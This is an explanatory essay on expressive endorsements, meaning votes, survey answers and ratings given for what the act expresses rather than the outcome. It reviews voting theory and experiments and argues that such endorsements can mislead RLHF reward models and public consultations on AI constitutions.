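# Learning human values when people endorse things to express who they are

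## What is an expressive endorsement?

An expressive endorsement is an act of approval that someone performs for the meaning of the act itself, regardless of its consequences. People endorse things when they vote, answer surveys, sign petitions, rate products or pick the better of two chatbot answers. Economists and political scientists have argued for decades that these acts often don't show what the person wants to happen. Someone may vote to stand with their own side, much as a fan cheers at a match, and care little about the policy attached to the vote. This is also a problem for AI developers, who train their systems partly on people's endorsements, notably through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Training on an approval that had nothing to do with outcomes can push a system towards outcomes nobody wanted.

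Suppose an AI company pays Joan to compare two chatbot answers about whether unemployment has fallen under the present government, which her party opposes. One answer gives the official figures, which are correct and show a clear fall. The other is vague and gloomy. Joan picks the gloomy answer and gives the accurate one a low mark. That evening, she has to decide whether to leave her job before she has found another. She relies on the accurate answer rather than the gloomy one and decides to take the risk, because work is easier to find than it was.

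Survey data hint at the same split. *Economic evaluations and partisan faultfinding*, a study of daily Gallup polling data, found that partisanship colours answers about society as a whole the most, and answers about the respondent's own finances less. This is only an analogy, since the data are poll answers and not ratings or decisions. *Expressive Survey Responding*, a review of the survey evidence, finds the evidence for insincere answers on divisive matters "limited and ambiguous", and argues that people often use factual claims as interchangeable justifications for loyalties that don't change. Both points are reasons for caution about the idea, reassuring to some researchers, that partisans who misreport their beliefs can still act on correct ones. So Joan illustrates the concept, but how many real raters resemble her is an empirical question.

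### What makes an endorsement expressive

An endorsement is any act of approving an option or a principle, such as a vote, a survey answer, a rating, a comparison, or a signature. It is outcome-directed (economists say "instrumental") when the person makes it to bring about some state of the world. It is expressive when the person makes it because they value the act itself, for example as a way to affirm an identity or show loyalty.

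Hamlin and Jennings (2011), in *Expressive Political Behaviour*, count value as expressive only if it comes from what an act means or symbolises. Someone who eats fruit for her health wants a later result, and someone who eats it for the taste gets what Hamlin and Jennings call a consumption benefit, so neither has an expressive motive. A shopper does have one if she refuses the fruit because of the country that grew it, and would refuse it even if no grower ever noticed. Hamlin and Jennings also exclude cases where an act expresses something but the wish to express it didn't motivate the act. A man who hits his thumb with a hammer cries out, and the cry expresses pain, but he doesn't cry out because he wants to express pain. By the same reasoning, a rater whose bad mood lowers all her scores is not endorsing expressively, because the scores reflect her mood but it isn't her reason for giving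 them.

Most real choices mix the two motives. Hamlin and Jennings imagine a committee member who would favour option X if she thought only about results and option Y if she thought only about what her vote expressed. Weighing both, she might pick X, Y or some compromise Z. She might pick Y even on a committee of one, where her choice settles the matter, because she still benefits from what it expresses. A larger committee makes her more likely to pick Y. This is the core of the low-cost theory, in which expressive motives prevail when one person's answer is unlikely to decide anything.

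Hamlin and Jennings think expression needs an audience, but that the audience can be oneself. On this view, people can express themselves even when they vote in a secret ballot or rate alone. In an experiment reported in *The Expressive Value of Answering Survey Questions* (Graham and Huber, 2022), survey participants could choose to answer additional questions. Most got some expressive benefit from answering, especially when the questions connected easily to party politics. The benefit seemed to come more from internal factors than from a wish to be heard by others.

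Joan's expressive answer is still genuine, because her loyalty to her party is as real as her need for a job. Hamlin and Jennings decline to treat either kind of preference as the true one by definition. But the company can't tell from her mark which answer she would want from the chatbot if something depended on it.

Outcome-directed endorsements can be altruistic, and expressive ones need not be moral. A voter who backs a candidate because she expects fewer people to die in a war wants an altruistic outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting* (2016) gives the example of Bob, who wants to express that he is a patriot and a tough guy, an identity that is not especially moral. He endorses hawkish military action, up to a nuclear attack on Russia, which would be a disaster for him. Even a vote for redistribution, as Hamlin and Jennings note, can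 give an uncharitable person an easy way to appear charitable. Some early writing can suggest a closer link between expression and morality. Hudelson (1987), in *A Note on the Empirical Adequacy of the Expressive Theory of Voting*, quotes Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky, two of the theory's main developers, on voting as "an outlet for one's moral sentiments".

### Telling it apart from its neighbours

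The company sees only a low mark beside an accurate answer. At least six other things could have produced that mark, and we can tell them apart by asking how the mark would change if something about Joan's situation changed.

She might be lying under social pressure. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, and Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, uses it to explain why revolutions take everyone by surprise. In September 1977, 16 months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study judged the Shah's position very secure. On Kuran's account such regimes look solid because people who dislike them keep quiet while the opposition seems weak. He writes the value to a person of publicly taking position *y*, when she privately holds position *x*, as

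*V*(*y* | *x*) = *R*(*y*) + *N*(*y* | *x*)

where *R* is what she gains or loses in reputation and *N* is the value of her integrity, which falls as *y* moves away from *x*. The benefit of the political outcome itself does not appear, because one person's stand hardly affects it. So Kuran's frightened citizen resembles an expressive voter in ignoring the outcome. The difference is that the citizen pays a private cost for her statement, while the expressive voter enjoys hers. Kuran defines the private position as the one a person would take in a secret ballot, and that supplies the test. If Joan's colleagues can see her marks, hide them. A mark that recovers was falsified, and a mark that stays low was not. (The vocabulary here is treacherous. *Acceptable Discourse*, a paper on pressure to voice popular opinions, uses "expressive utility" for the satisfaction of stating one's private view,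 which is close to Kuran's integrity term and narrower than the expressive value at issue here.)

Social desirability bias is milder because nobody threatens the respondent. She shifts her answer towards what people generally approve of, as when non-voters tell a pollster that they voted. Anonymity should reduce this bias too, but the direction of the error is a better way to tell it apart from expressive endorsement. Raters are expected to reward accuracy in factual answers, so a rater who wanted to look good to her employer would have given the official figures a higher mark. Joan's mark favours her own side instead. The distinction is less clear when a respondent wants to impress herself, since an answer that improves her self-image can meet Hamlin and Jennings' definition of expressive behaviour.

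Joan's low mark could also be strategic. Perhaps she expects low marks to teach the chatbot to stop giving good news about the government, and wants that result. Her mark is then outcome-directed, however partisan. We could test this by telling her, credibly, that the company will throw this batch of ratings away, which would remove a strategist's reason to mark the answer down but not an expressive rater's. The pattern of choices alone will not settle the question, as a parallel argument about elections shows. A voter who abandons her hopeless favourite for the second-best candidate, in order to stop the worst one, seems clearly outcome-directed. But Hamlin and Jennings report Brennan's reply that she may get more satisfaction from booing the worst candidate than from cheering the best.

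Joan may also have had no opinion at all. Survey researchers call an answer from someone with no view on the question a non-attitude, and they usually detect one by asking again. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a rater who scored the same chatbot reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The reply contained nothing to have a preference about. But Joan would give about the same mark if asked again next month.

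Preferences that people construct on the spot are harder to separate from expressive endorsements, because they contain some real information. People often have no ready-made ranking, so they build one from whatever the question brings to mind, and they choose differently when a treatment has a "90% survival rate" than when it has a "10% mortality rate". Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who scored a chatbot's neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. They suggest this is because the reply can look balanced or evasive, depending on which thought is most prominent. Rewording the question should change a constructed preference, while Joan's mark should depend on which party the answer favors. To test this, we could keep the wording and the quality of the evidence the same, change the figures to favor her side, and see if her mark goes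 up. But swapping the parties would also move her mark if she had sincerely talked herself into finding the accurate answer badly argued, so the test can't distinguish this, which researchers call congenial inference, from deliberate misreporting.

Joan would pass the consistency tests that catch non-attitudes and constructed preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into non-attitudes, constructed preferences, measurement artifacts and genuine preferences. They do not claim this list is complete, and it has no category for expressive answers. Joan gives the same mark when asked again, keeps it when the question is reworded, and treats similar answers alike, so she would presumably count as having a genuine preference. Of the signs of genuineness they list, the one that might show that her answer is expressive is whether it predicts what she does.

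But behaviour can mislead too, because of the sixth neighbour, the sincere ideal that a person fails to live up to. A man who says everyone should eat less meat and then orders a steak shows the same gap between word and deed as Joan, but he may still want the outcome he endorsed. One way to check is to offer him that outcome without the struggle, such as a canteen that stops serving meat. If he accepts, his ideal was outcome-directed and his will was weak. Joan would turn down a chatbot that always answers in the way she rewarded, including when she needs job advice.

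This last test is the least reliable of the six, because a person can both hold an ideal and enjoy expressing it. Hamlin and Jennings describe an argument by Brennan and Lomasky about merit goods, which are roughly goods that people buy less of than they would on reflection. Because voting requires little of the voter and is somewhat ceremonial, it may reveal a person's considered view of such goods better than shopping does. If so, people sometimes show ideals in expressive settings that their daily choices hide, and a gap between what they endorse and what they do is not enough to discredit the endorsement.

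### Where AI training collects endorsements

RLHF turns comparisons like Joan's into changes in an AI system's behaviour. Much later work builds on the account in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained a language model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer and to express the prediction as a single score. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its outputs earned higher scores. Contractors preferred the outputs of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3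 without this training, which had 175 billion. Developers now also use other signals, such as answers that a program can check, but Ghafouri and colleagues maintain that human preference data remains central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

Each step depends on the assumption that an endorsement reports an outcome the rater wants. In the comparison step, the assumption is that Joan picks the answer she would want the chatbot to give. The reward model then generalizes from her choice to answers she never saw, so if enough raters share her habit, good news about the government scores badly even when the person asking is deciding whether to leave a job. The reinforcement step trains the chatbot to produce more of whatever scores well, on the assumption that a higher score means a better result. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the model to the "stated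 preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values at large. That caveat is about whose preferences the model learns, while Joan's case raises a separate doubt about what a stated preference is a preference for. Checking the finished model with more raters, as they did, would not remove this doubt if the new raters had the same habit, though their separate automatic tests of truthfulness might show some of the damage.

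According to Ghafouri and colleagues, RLHF assumes that people have preferences about the responses, that the rating task captures those preferences, and that combining many ratings recovers the true signal when raters disagree. Joan has a stable preference about how to mark the accurate answer, and the task captures it. The problem is the further assumption that a preference about how to mark an answer is also a preference about which answer people should get. Their paper does not discuss this assumption, and the link from expressive voting to ratings is an inference from two literatures that have developed mostly separately.

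Endorsements also reach AI systems through written principles. An AI constitution is a set of principles that a developer uses to train or guide a system. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using the principles, then judges pairs of answers by them. These judgments replace many of the human comparisons that would otherwise train the reward model. Someone still has to choose the principles. Developers can write them in-house or run surveys and public consultations in which people approve or reject proposed rules.

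Here the organisers make the assumption when they take a participant's tick beside "agree" to mean that she wants to live with systems that follow the rule. The drafters make it again when they treat support for a sentence as support for the effects of applying it. Once a model judges its own answers against the text, those effects extend to many conversations that no participant had in mind. Joan, if asked, would probably agree that a chatbot should report the facts whichever party they favour. She might mean it, or she might enjoy thinking of herself as fair-minded. Meanwhile, her comparisons push the reward model the other way. A developer who collected both would have two conflicting endorsements from her, and neither would show which chatbot she would rather consult before resigning from her job.

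## Do people vote for things they would not choose?

Joan's low mark is one among thousands, so she has little reason to think it will change the chatbot. Voters in large elections have even less influence, and economists have argued since the 1950s about how this affects their choices. *Experimental Evidence on Expressive Voting* (Tyran and Wagner, 2016) cites an estimate that the average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the American presidential election of 2008. In early economic models of voting, Anthony Downs and Gordon Tullock concluded that someone who votes only to change the result should stay at home if the trip to the polling station is even slightly tedious, yet a great many people vote anyway.

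James Buchanan seems to have been the first economist to suggest, in 1954, that voters have motives such models leave out. Because the majority decides what a voter gets, she is freer than a shopper to choose for reasons other than wanting the result. Thirty years later, Buchanan and Geoffrey Brennan compared voting to cheering at a match. In *Democracy and Decision* (1993), Brennan and Loren Lomasky turned the idea into the low-cost theory, so named because a voter who is unlikely to affect the result gives up little by expressing herself.

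### The rule, and an uncharitable town

Suppose a voter has to choose between A and B. Let *G* be what she would gain if A won instead of B, counting everything about the result that she cares about, including other people's welfare. *G* is negative if she would rather B won. Let *E* be what she gains from the act of voting for A rather than B, whoever wins. With *p* as the pivot probability, the chance that her vote decides the outcome, she votes for A if

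*p* × *G* + *E* > 0

A small *p* shrinks the first term but not the second. If *G* and *E* are both positive, we can't tell from her vote which one motivated her, and the difference hardly matters for predicting the election. The theory adds something new when *G* is negative and *E* is positive, meaning she wants B to win but likes voting for A.

Tullock described voters like this in 1971, in an article called "The Charity of the Uncharitable". Picture a town of 1,000 voters, and suppose someone asks each of them privately to give $100 to a charity. Each would get $1 worth of satisfaction from saying yes. The decision is hers alone, so *p* is 1, the sum comes to −$100 + $1 = −$99, and she refuses. The town then votes on whether to tax everyone $100 and give the money to the same charity. A voter who puts her chance of deciding the result at 1 in 1,000 now gets

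(1/1,000 × −$100) + $1 = $0.90

and votes yes. Everyone else does the same sum, the tax passes unanimously, and each voter ends up $99 worse off, by her own reckoning, than if they had all voted no. She would have voted no only if she had put her chance of deciding the result above 1 in 100. Nor can she escape by changing her mind, because once she expects her neighbours to vote yes, her own no would save her nothing.

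In a national election, even a small expressive gain can determine how someone votes. If one vote has a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election, a result worth $100,000 to the voter adds about a sixth of a cent to the expected value of voting for it. One cent's worth of satisfaction from voting the other way would outweigh that.

### Who the vote is for

*E* can stand for several satisfactions. Most economists who use the theory have had in mind a voter who affirms something to herself, such as that she is generous or patriotic. Tyran and Wagner doubt that voting is the most natural way to do that. They think voters are more likely to want to express their values to other people, and they cite field research by Stefano DellaVigna and colleagues, *Voting to Tell Others*. But the secret ballot limits how much this motive can explain. Neighbours may notice whether someone voted, but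 she can tell them whatever she likes about how she voted. So a wish to impress them should affect turnout more than it affects the choice on the ballot, unless she minds lying.

Other voters like to be on the winning side. Researchers call this bandwagon voting, and it resembles expressive voting in that the voter doesn't care what the result will do. But a loyal party supporter gets the same satisfaction from her vote when her party is 20 points behind, while a bandwagon voter would switch sides. An experimenter who changes how voters expect others to vote can therefore shift bandwagon votes and mistake the shift for an effect of *p*.

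### Objections to the theory

Critics such as Donald Green and Ian Shapiro have called expressive explanations ad hoc. Economists predicted that people wouldn't vote, and when people did, economists added a term, *E*, that could take whatever value fit the facts. If *E* can be anything, no vote could count against the theory. This is a fair complaint about expressive motives in general, but the low-cost theory makes a prediction that could fail. If *p* falls while the voters and the proposal stay the same, some people should switch from the option they want to the option they like voting for, and nobody should switch the other way.

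Another objection is that the people in Tullock's town may care a little about the charity. Suppose that a dollar in the charity's hands is worth one cent of her own money to each voter, and that she gets nothing from the act of voting. She won't donate $100 alone, because the donation would be worth only $1 to her. But the tax costs her $100 and raises $100,000, which is worth $1,000 to her, so she would impose it if she were a dictator. A town that refuses to donate and then votes for the tax therefore hasn't shown that anyone voted expressively. John Carter and Stephen Guerette raised a version of this problem in 1992. Moving from the private decision to the vote changes both the voter's chance of deciding, *p*, and how much the charity receives, so a good test has to change only *p*.

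Altruism can also make it sensible to vote in a national election. If a voter thinks the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of 300 million people, and she cares about them as much as about herself, the result is worth $30 billion to her. A 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election is then worth $500, which is enough reason to vote. However, this voter backs the same candidate she would appoint if the choice were hers alone. A small *p* shrinks the first term but doesn't change its sign. So this kind of altruism can explain why people turn out, but not why anyone would vote against the outcome she wants.

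Gerry Mackie, a political theorist who critically examined the expressive theory in 2011, thinks that voters can want to contribute to a result without believing that they alone decide it. Someone who helps push a stalled car wants it to move, even if the others could have managed without her. If voters think like this, we shouldn't multiply the value of the result by *p*, the chance that one vote decides it, and a vote can be aimed entirely at the outcome even when *p* is zero. Defenders of Brennan and Lomasky's theory can answer this only with evidence. A contributor should vote the same way however likely her vote is to decide the result, so if people change their votes as *p* falls, something besides the wish to contribute must be influencing them. If they don't, Mackie's view looks better than Brennan and Lomasky's.

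### Experiments with money at stake

Most of the experiments that Tyran and Wagner survey give people some money and ask them to vote on giving it away. Carter and Guerette ran the first one, but without a vote. Each subject decided alone whether to donate part of $2, knowing that the decision had either a high or a low probability of taking effect. Carter and Guerette found no clear sign that people were more generous when their decision was less likely to take effect.

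Alastair Fischer's 1996 experiment, with a class of 82 students, was closer to an election. Fischer gave 200 Australian dollars to one student, drawn at random, and different rules determined whether the student kept it or a charity got it. Under one rule, the student's own vote had no effect on the money. Comparing that rule with the others gives a significant result only after leaving out the 62 students who made the same choice under all eight rules, and leaving them out makes switching easier to find.

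In classroom experiments published in 2004, Tyran had 220 subjects vote in groups of 10 or 30 on whether to donate their money, about $10 each, to a charity. He also asked how they expected the rest of their group to vote. If the proposal passed, one version took everyone's money and another took money only from those who had voted yes. The low-cost theory predicts that, in the first version, people who expect a close vote will approve less often than those who expect a landslide either way, because their own votes are more likely to decide whether they lose the money. Tyran found no such dip. The more approval people expected from others, the more they approved themselves, which looks like bandwagon voting.

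Ivo Bischoff and Henrik Egbert used the same basic design in 2013 with 418 subjects and eight referenda, and told subjects how popular each proposal had been in earlier votes. People voted more often for charities they thought important and for charities that others supported. They were also more likely to vote to donate when they thought their vote was unlikely to be pivotal. This is one of the two studies that Tyran and Wagner count as clearly supporting the low-cost theory. But the experimenters did not assign subjects' beliefs about being pivotal, so people who felt powerless may have been more generous for other reasons.

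The other clearly supportive study assigned *p* directly. Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni's *Moral Bias in Large Elections* (2006), an early draft of their 2009 paper, set up a choice between a fair option and a selfish one. In the draft, everybody earned about 1 unit if the fair option won. If the selfish option won, the people who could vote earned 1.25 and the other group, which was usually larger and could not vote, earned nothing. Voting cost 0.10 and abstaining was free. The computer picked one active voter at random and carried out that person's choice, so each of the *n* active voters had exactly a 1/*n* chance of deciding.

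Researchers call this procedure a random dictator, and it lets them work out what each kind of person should do. A selfish voter expects to gain 0.125/*n* by voting instead of abstaining, because if she abstains and the computer picks her, a coin toss decides. That covers the 0.10 cost of voting only if she is the sole active voter. An altruist who wants the fair option to win should also stop voting as *n* grows, because her vote is less likely to decide the outcome. An expressive voter gets her reward from voting for the fair option however large *n* is. So if people keep voting for the fair option as their chance of deciding falls, expression is the most likely reason.

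The draft's results held up in the 2009 paper. In the draft, with 29 students, votes for the selfish option fell sharply as *p* fell, and votes for the fair option hardly changed. The 2009 experiment had 104 subjects in groups of 4 to 24, and a vote's chance of deciding the outcome ranged from 9% to 100%. Tyran and Wagner report that a lower chance of deciding raised support for the fair option and cut support for the selfish one by more. Fewer than half of those who voted chose the fair option.

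Feddersen and colleagues also checked in the draft whether altruism alone could explain their data. It could do so only if active voters valued the payoffs of people in the other group as much as their own, and those of inactive people in their own group four times as much. They rightly call this implausible, although they tested only one simple form of altruism. Abstention is a bigger weakness in their case. Much of the shift towards fairness seems to have come from selfish people abstaining once they no longer gained by voting, and people who abstain haven't voted for something they would not choose.

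In *Non-consequentialist voting*, Shayo and Harel (2012) looked for people who change their choice when it is less likely to count. They put 360 people in groups of six, in which four regular voters and two observers chose how to divide $50 among the regular voters. The observers got none of this money, whatever the outcome. A computer picked one person's choice to decide the split, and each regular voter's chance of being picked ranged from 24% down to 0.01%. The share of regular voters who chose an equal split was 29% when that chance was 24%, and 40% when it was 0.01%. Among the observers, between 75% and 100% chose an equal split at every probability.

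Their design also accounts for careless votes. When a vote has a 0.01% chance of counting, a selfish person has little reason to read the screen carefully, and a random click on the equal split looks just like a generous one. So the experimenters added a third option, which paid the decisive voter no less and the other three regular voters strictly less. Nobody has a good reason to pick it, so the votes it gets show roughly how often people choose by mistake. *Non-consequentialist voting* estimates that at least 12.5% of subjects had motives unrelated to consequences. Tyran and Wagner are more cautious about the result because the difference between 29% and 40% is significant only at the 10% level.

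In a 2014 experiment with 459 subjects, Emir Kamenica and Louisa Egan Brad did not find that people vote for things they would not choose. Members of groups of nine started with $5, $10 or $15 and chose between keeping these amounts and sharing everything equally. Some groups decided by majority vote. In others, one randomly selected member decided for the group, and the rest made a hypothetical choice that they knew would change nothing. Overall, 49% of choices were for sharing, and this rate didn't depend on whether the person choosing had all the power, some of it or none. People's political views predicted their choices to some extent, and this didn't vary with their power either. If people had chosen sharing to express an ideology when doing so cost them little, those whose choices couldn't count should have followed their ideology most closely.

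In two more redistribution experiments, both co-authored by Tyran, rich voters had to say whether they would give up money to poorer ones. In one, those who thought they were pivotal were no less generous than the rest. In the other, they were less generous, as the theory predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Tyran and Wagner count two studies that clearly support the low-cost theory, three that support it weakly and four that don't support it. This count may slightly overstate the support, since the three weakly supportive studies include both Fischer's and the one with a non-significant result. The field is small, and Tyran co-wrote three of the nine studies, none of them among the two that clearly support the theory.

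Two experiments outside the tally had opposite results. In *Ethical versus Selfish Motivations and Turnout in Small and Large Electorates*, Morton and Tyran (2012) held real votes, without a random dictator, among 6 to 600 people who were not students. Where the two sides were equal in size, the chance of casting a decisive vote fell from about 78% in the smallest electorate to 0.09% in the largest. Of the voters whose selfish interest favored another option, 9% to 15% chose the ethical one, regardless of the size of the electorate. Of the voters who were in a minority and personally preferred the ethical option, 10% to 15% voted with the majority instead, and this bandwagon voting cancelled some of the benefit of ethical voting.

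Ginzburg, Guerra and Lekfuangfu (2020), in *Counting on My Vote Not Counting*, found what the theory predicts. Their committees voted on a proposal, framed as a charitable donation, that every member would have to pay for if it passed. A higher share of members voted for it when the committee was larger or the rules made the proposal harder to pass. In the version published in 2022 under the same title, they state that their model predicts this only under certain conditions. Among other things, members differ in how many steps ahead they think about one another's votes, and someone who doesn't think about the others at all may not realise that her vote is unlikely to count.

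### Why the experiments disagree

An experiment can find no effect of *p* even if many of its subjects vote expressively, because only some of them will change their votes when *p* changes. Suppose a generous vote costs a person $10 if it is decisive, and an experimenter lowers *p* from 1 in 5 to 1 in 1,000. The expected cost of voting generously falls from $2 to 1 cent. Only people who get between 1 cent and $2 worth of satisfaction from the vote will switch. Those who get more will vote generously both times, and those who get less will refuse both times. If few subjects fall in that range, the experiment will show little effect. The 29% of Shayo and Harel's regular voters who chose the equal split at the higher *p* may have included both altruists and people with strong expressive motives, and we can't tell them apart from the effect of *p*.

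A null result is therefore weaker evidence against expressive voting than against the low-cost theory of it. A person who votes for the fair option whatever it costs her may be acting on principle. But if she would do the same as the sole decider, her vote matches what she would choose, and observers can safely read it as a choice.

Both ways of changing *p* have problems. Enlarging the electorate makes each vote less likely to decide the result, but it also raises more money and imposes the result on more people, which gives altruists a reason to change their votes. A random dictator avoids this by fixing *p* exactly. But it requires telling people a probability, and Tyran and Wagner point out that people seldom think about probabilities when they vote. It also makes one person fully responsible for the result. Choosing this way may not feel much like voting. A researcher interviewed in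 Nautilus' *Envy at the Ballot Box* reports that people in groups did not become more generous or more selfish, but were more willing to destroy another person's money for no gain. A random-dictator condition with groups of 49 showed that majority voting made people more envious than merely belonging to a group did.

Sharing responsibility could also hide expressive voting. When someone is one of many voters, a generous vote is less likely to change what they end up with, but a selfish vote is also easier to live with. If both effects operate at once, lowering *p* could leave the vote totals unchanged. In *Moral transgressions by groups*, Feess, Kerzenmacher and Muehlheusser (2021) had groups of three vote on whether to do something immoral, and found that people voted for it more often when the rule required more votes. The effect remained when they looked only at pivotal votes, so voters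 weren't just relying on others to do it. This result is also awkward for the theory, because a stricter rule raised support for an immoral proposal here and for a charitable one in Ginzburg and colleagues' experiment. Perhaps people are more willing to vote yes when the rule requires more yes votes.

The *p* in the formula is the voter's own estimate of the chance of deciding the outcome. Tyran and Wagner mention an experiment by Ingolf Dittmann and colleagues in which the amounts people would pay for the right to vote fitted people who cared about the outcome but misjudged their chance of deciding it, and did not fit expressive or ordinary outcome-directed motives. Voters who misjudge that chance may not notice when an experimenter lowers it.

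Finally, nearly all these experiments assume that people want to express fairness or generosity. A student in a laboratory may not care much about showing either to strangers. Tyran and Wagner recommend studying group identity instead, which is closer to what the crowd at the match expresses by cheering.

### Real elections

Real voters have identities, but researchers can't assign them a pivot probability. French elections come close to a natural experiment. In parliamentary and local elections, the top two candidates advance to a second round, and a third joins them only if more than 12.5% of registered citizens voted for her. Pons and Tricaud (2018), in *Expressive Voting and Its Cost*, compared districts where the third candidate just passed this threshold with districts where she just missed it. The two groups should otherwise be alike, so differences in the second round should be due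 to her presence.

In the 2017 working paper, Pons and Tricaud report that a third candidate raised the share of registered citizens who voted for any candidate by 7.2 percentage points and lowered the share who voted for one of the top two by 6.0 points. They estimate that between 45.5% and 72.7% of her voters would otherwise have supported one of the top two. Most of these voters abandoned the candidate closest to her politically, even when the first round had shown that she had little chance. In 19.2% of such races, this caused the candidate they liked least to win. The candidate they abandoned would have beaten either rival in a two-way race, so the result also went against the majority's preference.

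This is strong evidence that many people don't vote to get the best available result. But unlike the people in Tullock's town, these voters would have chosen the candidate they voted for if the decision had been theirs alone. Pons and Tricaud call a vote expressive when it follows the voter's preference among the candidates regardless of their chances. Observers can learn more about what a voter wants from this kind of vote than from a tactical one. Some of these voters may also have had a later outcome in mind, such as building up a small party for the next election.

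Germany gives each voter two votes, one for a party list and one for a local candidate. In *On the Extent of Strategic Voting*, Spenkuch used the incentives this creates to estimate how many people vote tactically. About 35% abandoned their favourite candidate when she had no chance, while roughly two thirds stayed with her. Spenkuch's later paper, *Expressive vs. strategic voters* (2018), tested the two standard accounts of voting against German results. In one, voters consider only the cases where their vote could decide the result, and in the other, they enjoy supporting their favourite. Neither account could explain the main features of the data, and voters didn't divide neatly into sincere and strategic types, which makes it harder to identify the expressive voters in an electorate and correct for them.

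A few elections do push *p* to zero. In some French overseas territories, voting used to continue after the media had published exit polls from the mainland. Rebecca Morton and colleagues estimated in 2015 that this information cut turnout by about 11%. Many people voted anyway, and Tyran and Wagner regard those votes as purely expressive, since they could no longer affect the result. This shows that people will vote when they have no chance of deciding the election, but not that they would vote for a candidate they didn't want.

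The Brexit vote looks more like Tullock's town. After the 2016 referendum, many Leave voters said they would have voted Remain if they had thought Leave could win. They appear to have voted in protest without wanting to leave, but their regret is weak evidence of this, because some may have wanted to leave when they voted and then been alarmed by the news in the days that followed.

Party loyalty raises the same difficulty. In the model in *Social Polarization and Partisan Voting in Representative Democracies*, social identity affects votes directly, through expression, and indirectly, through beliefs about what representatives will do in office. A voter who always backs her own party may enjoy doing so, or she may expect the other party's politicians to treat people like her badly.

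### Partisan answers to factual questions

In *Partisan bias and expressive voting* (2018), Robbett and Matthews avoided several of these problems by having people vote on facts. They asked American Democrats and Republicans multiple-choice questions with correct answers, about topics such as climate change, immigration and police shootings. As they explain in Nieman Lab's *Democrats and Republicans disagree about Covid-19 facts* (2020), some participants answered as individuals and earned a bonus when they were right, while others answered as voters in small groups and earned it when the majority of the group was right. Giving a wrong but loyal answer was sure to lose an individual the bonus, but it would lose a voter the bonus only if her vote tipped the majority.

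On most questions, the voters' answers differed substantially by party, generally in the direction that favoured their own side. Individuals were much less partisan and far more likely to answer correctly when the truth was unwelcome to their party. Republicans shifted more than Democrats. Altruism might explain votes for charity, but it can't explain this partisan voting, because a voter who cared about the rest of her group would want the majority to be right.

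Laziness might explain some of it. A voter whose answer probably won't matter has less reason to think hard, and her quick answer may lean towards her party even if she has no wish to express loyalty. Robbett and Matthews also let people see corrective information, and partisan gaps narrowed, especially when it was free. Voters generally didn't buy it when it had a price. Free information should have made no difference if every partisan answer had been a deliberate show of loyalty, so at least some of these voters apparently didn't know the answer. Survey researchers who pay for correct answers have the same difficulty telling loyalty from a lack of thought or knowledge.

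In another study, the gap between the parties was about the same whether people voted in groups or answered individually. In spring 2020 Robbett and Matthews asked more than 600 Americans questions about Covid-19, expecting people to broadly agree on the facts. One question asked how many tests the United States had completed per million residents, at a time when Italy had completed about 3,000. The correct range was 100 to 2,000. Voters, in groups of nine, earned a reward if at least five of them were right, while individuals were paid for their own accuracy. Nieman Lab reports that 34.2% of Republican voters and 14.2% of Democratic voters said America had tested at least as much as Italy, compared with 33.7% of Republicans and 12.6% of Democrats who answered individually. The gap was 20 points when a single answer was unlikely to matter and 21 points when it was sure to. A question about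 the death rate produced a similar pattern.

Together, the two studies suggest that people give partisan answers for different reasons. In the earlier experiment, making people responsible for their answers removed much of the partisanship. In the later one, many people seem to have believed what they said. Robbett and Matthews speculate that conflicting information early in the pandemic may have led people to believe different accounts. Someone who saw only the votes couldn't tell the two cases apart.

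### What other people can learn from the votes

Later voters may see only the earlier votes and take them as evidence about what is true. Gradwohl, Hillman and Spruk (2026) model this in *Moral Inversion* with a line of people who take turns endorsing one of two accounts, H or L. Each person sees the earlier endorsements and has a private clue. She gets a payoff of 1 for endorsing the true account, plus an expressive payoff *v* for endorsing L whether or not it is true. She therefore endorses H only if her confidence in it is at least (1 + *v*)/2. If *v* = 0.2, this threshold is 60%, so someone who is 55% sure of H still endorses L. This can happen even though she is rewarded for being right regardless of whether her endorsement decides anything.

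Everybody in the model knows about *v* and discounts endorsements of L, but the people in line can still settle on the wrong account. Once past endorsements favor one account strongly enough, each person follows them whatever her own clue suggests, so later endorsements reveal nothing new. Gradwohl and colleagues have in mind cases like the Dreyfus affair, in which a French court condemned an innocent officer while the actual spy won public applause, though they leave out the coercion and prejudice that also shaped such cases. If strong private clues are rarer than weak ones, a larger expressive payoff makes a false consensus on L more likely. It also makes any consensus on L less reliable.

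With other patterns of evidence, a larger payoff can do the opposite. If a single endorsement of L is at first enough to make everyone else follow, raising *v* makes onlookers give that endorsement less weight. The next people then still consult their own clues, and L prevails only after more evidence has come in. Gradwohl and colleagues show that this can make a false consensus rarer and a consensus on L more trustworthy, although a large enough increase in *v* always restores the ordinary result.

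Wanting to be right can also make group decisions worse. *When Voters Like to Be Right*, a theoretical paper on committees, shows that members who enjoy voting for the correct option can fail to pool what they know, even though they also want the committee to choose that option. A member who cares about her own record may vote for whatever already looks likely to be correct, without revealing her evidence against it. The paper suggests that committees will decide better if nobody holds members individually responsible for voting correctly. Robbett and Matthews found that people gave more accurate answers when their own money depended on them, but a rule that makes each answer more honest might still leave the group with less information.

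## How much of what people say in surveys is expressive?

Someone who answers an anonymous opinion survey usually decides nothing and loses nothing by answering badly. If the low-cost theory is right, many survey answers should be expressive. Political scientists in the United States have looked for such answers since 2004, mostly in response to factual questions. They use the term "expressive responding" for giving answers that are more partisan than one's underlying perceptions. Most accept that it happens, but they disagree about how common it is and whether people know they are doing it.

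### Two routes to the same answer

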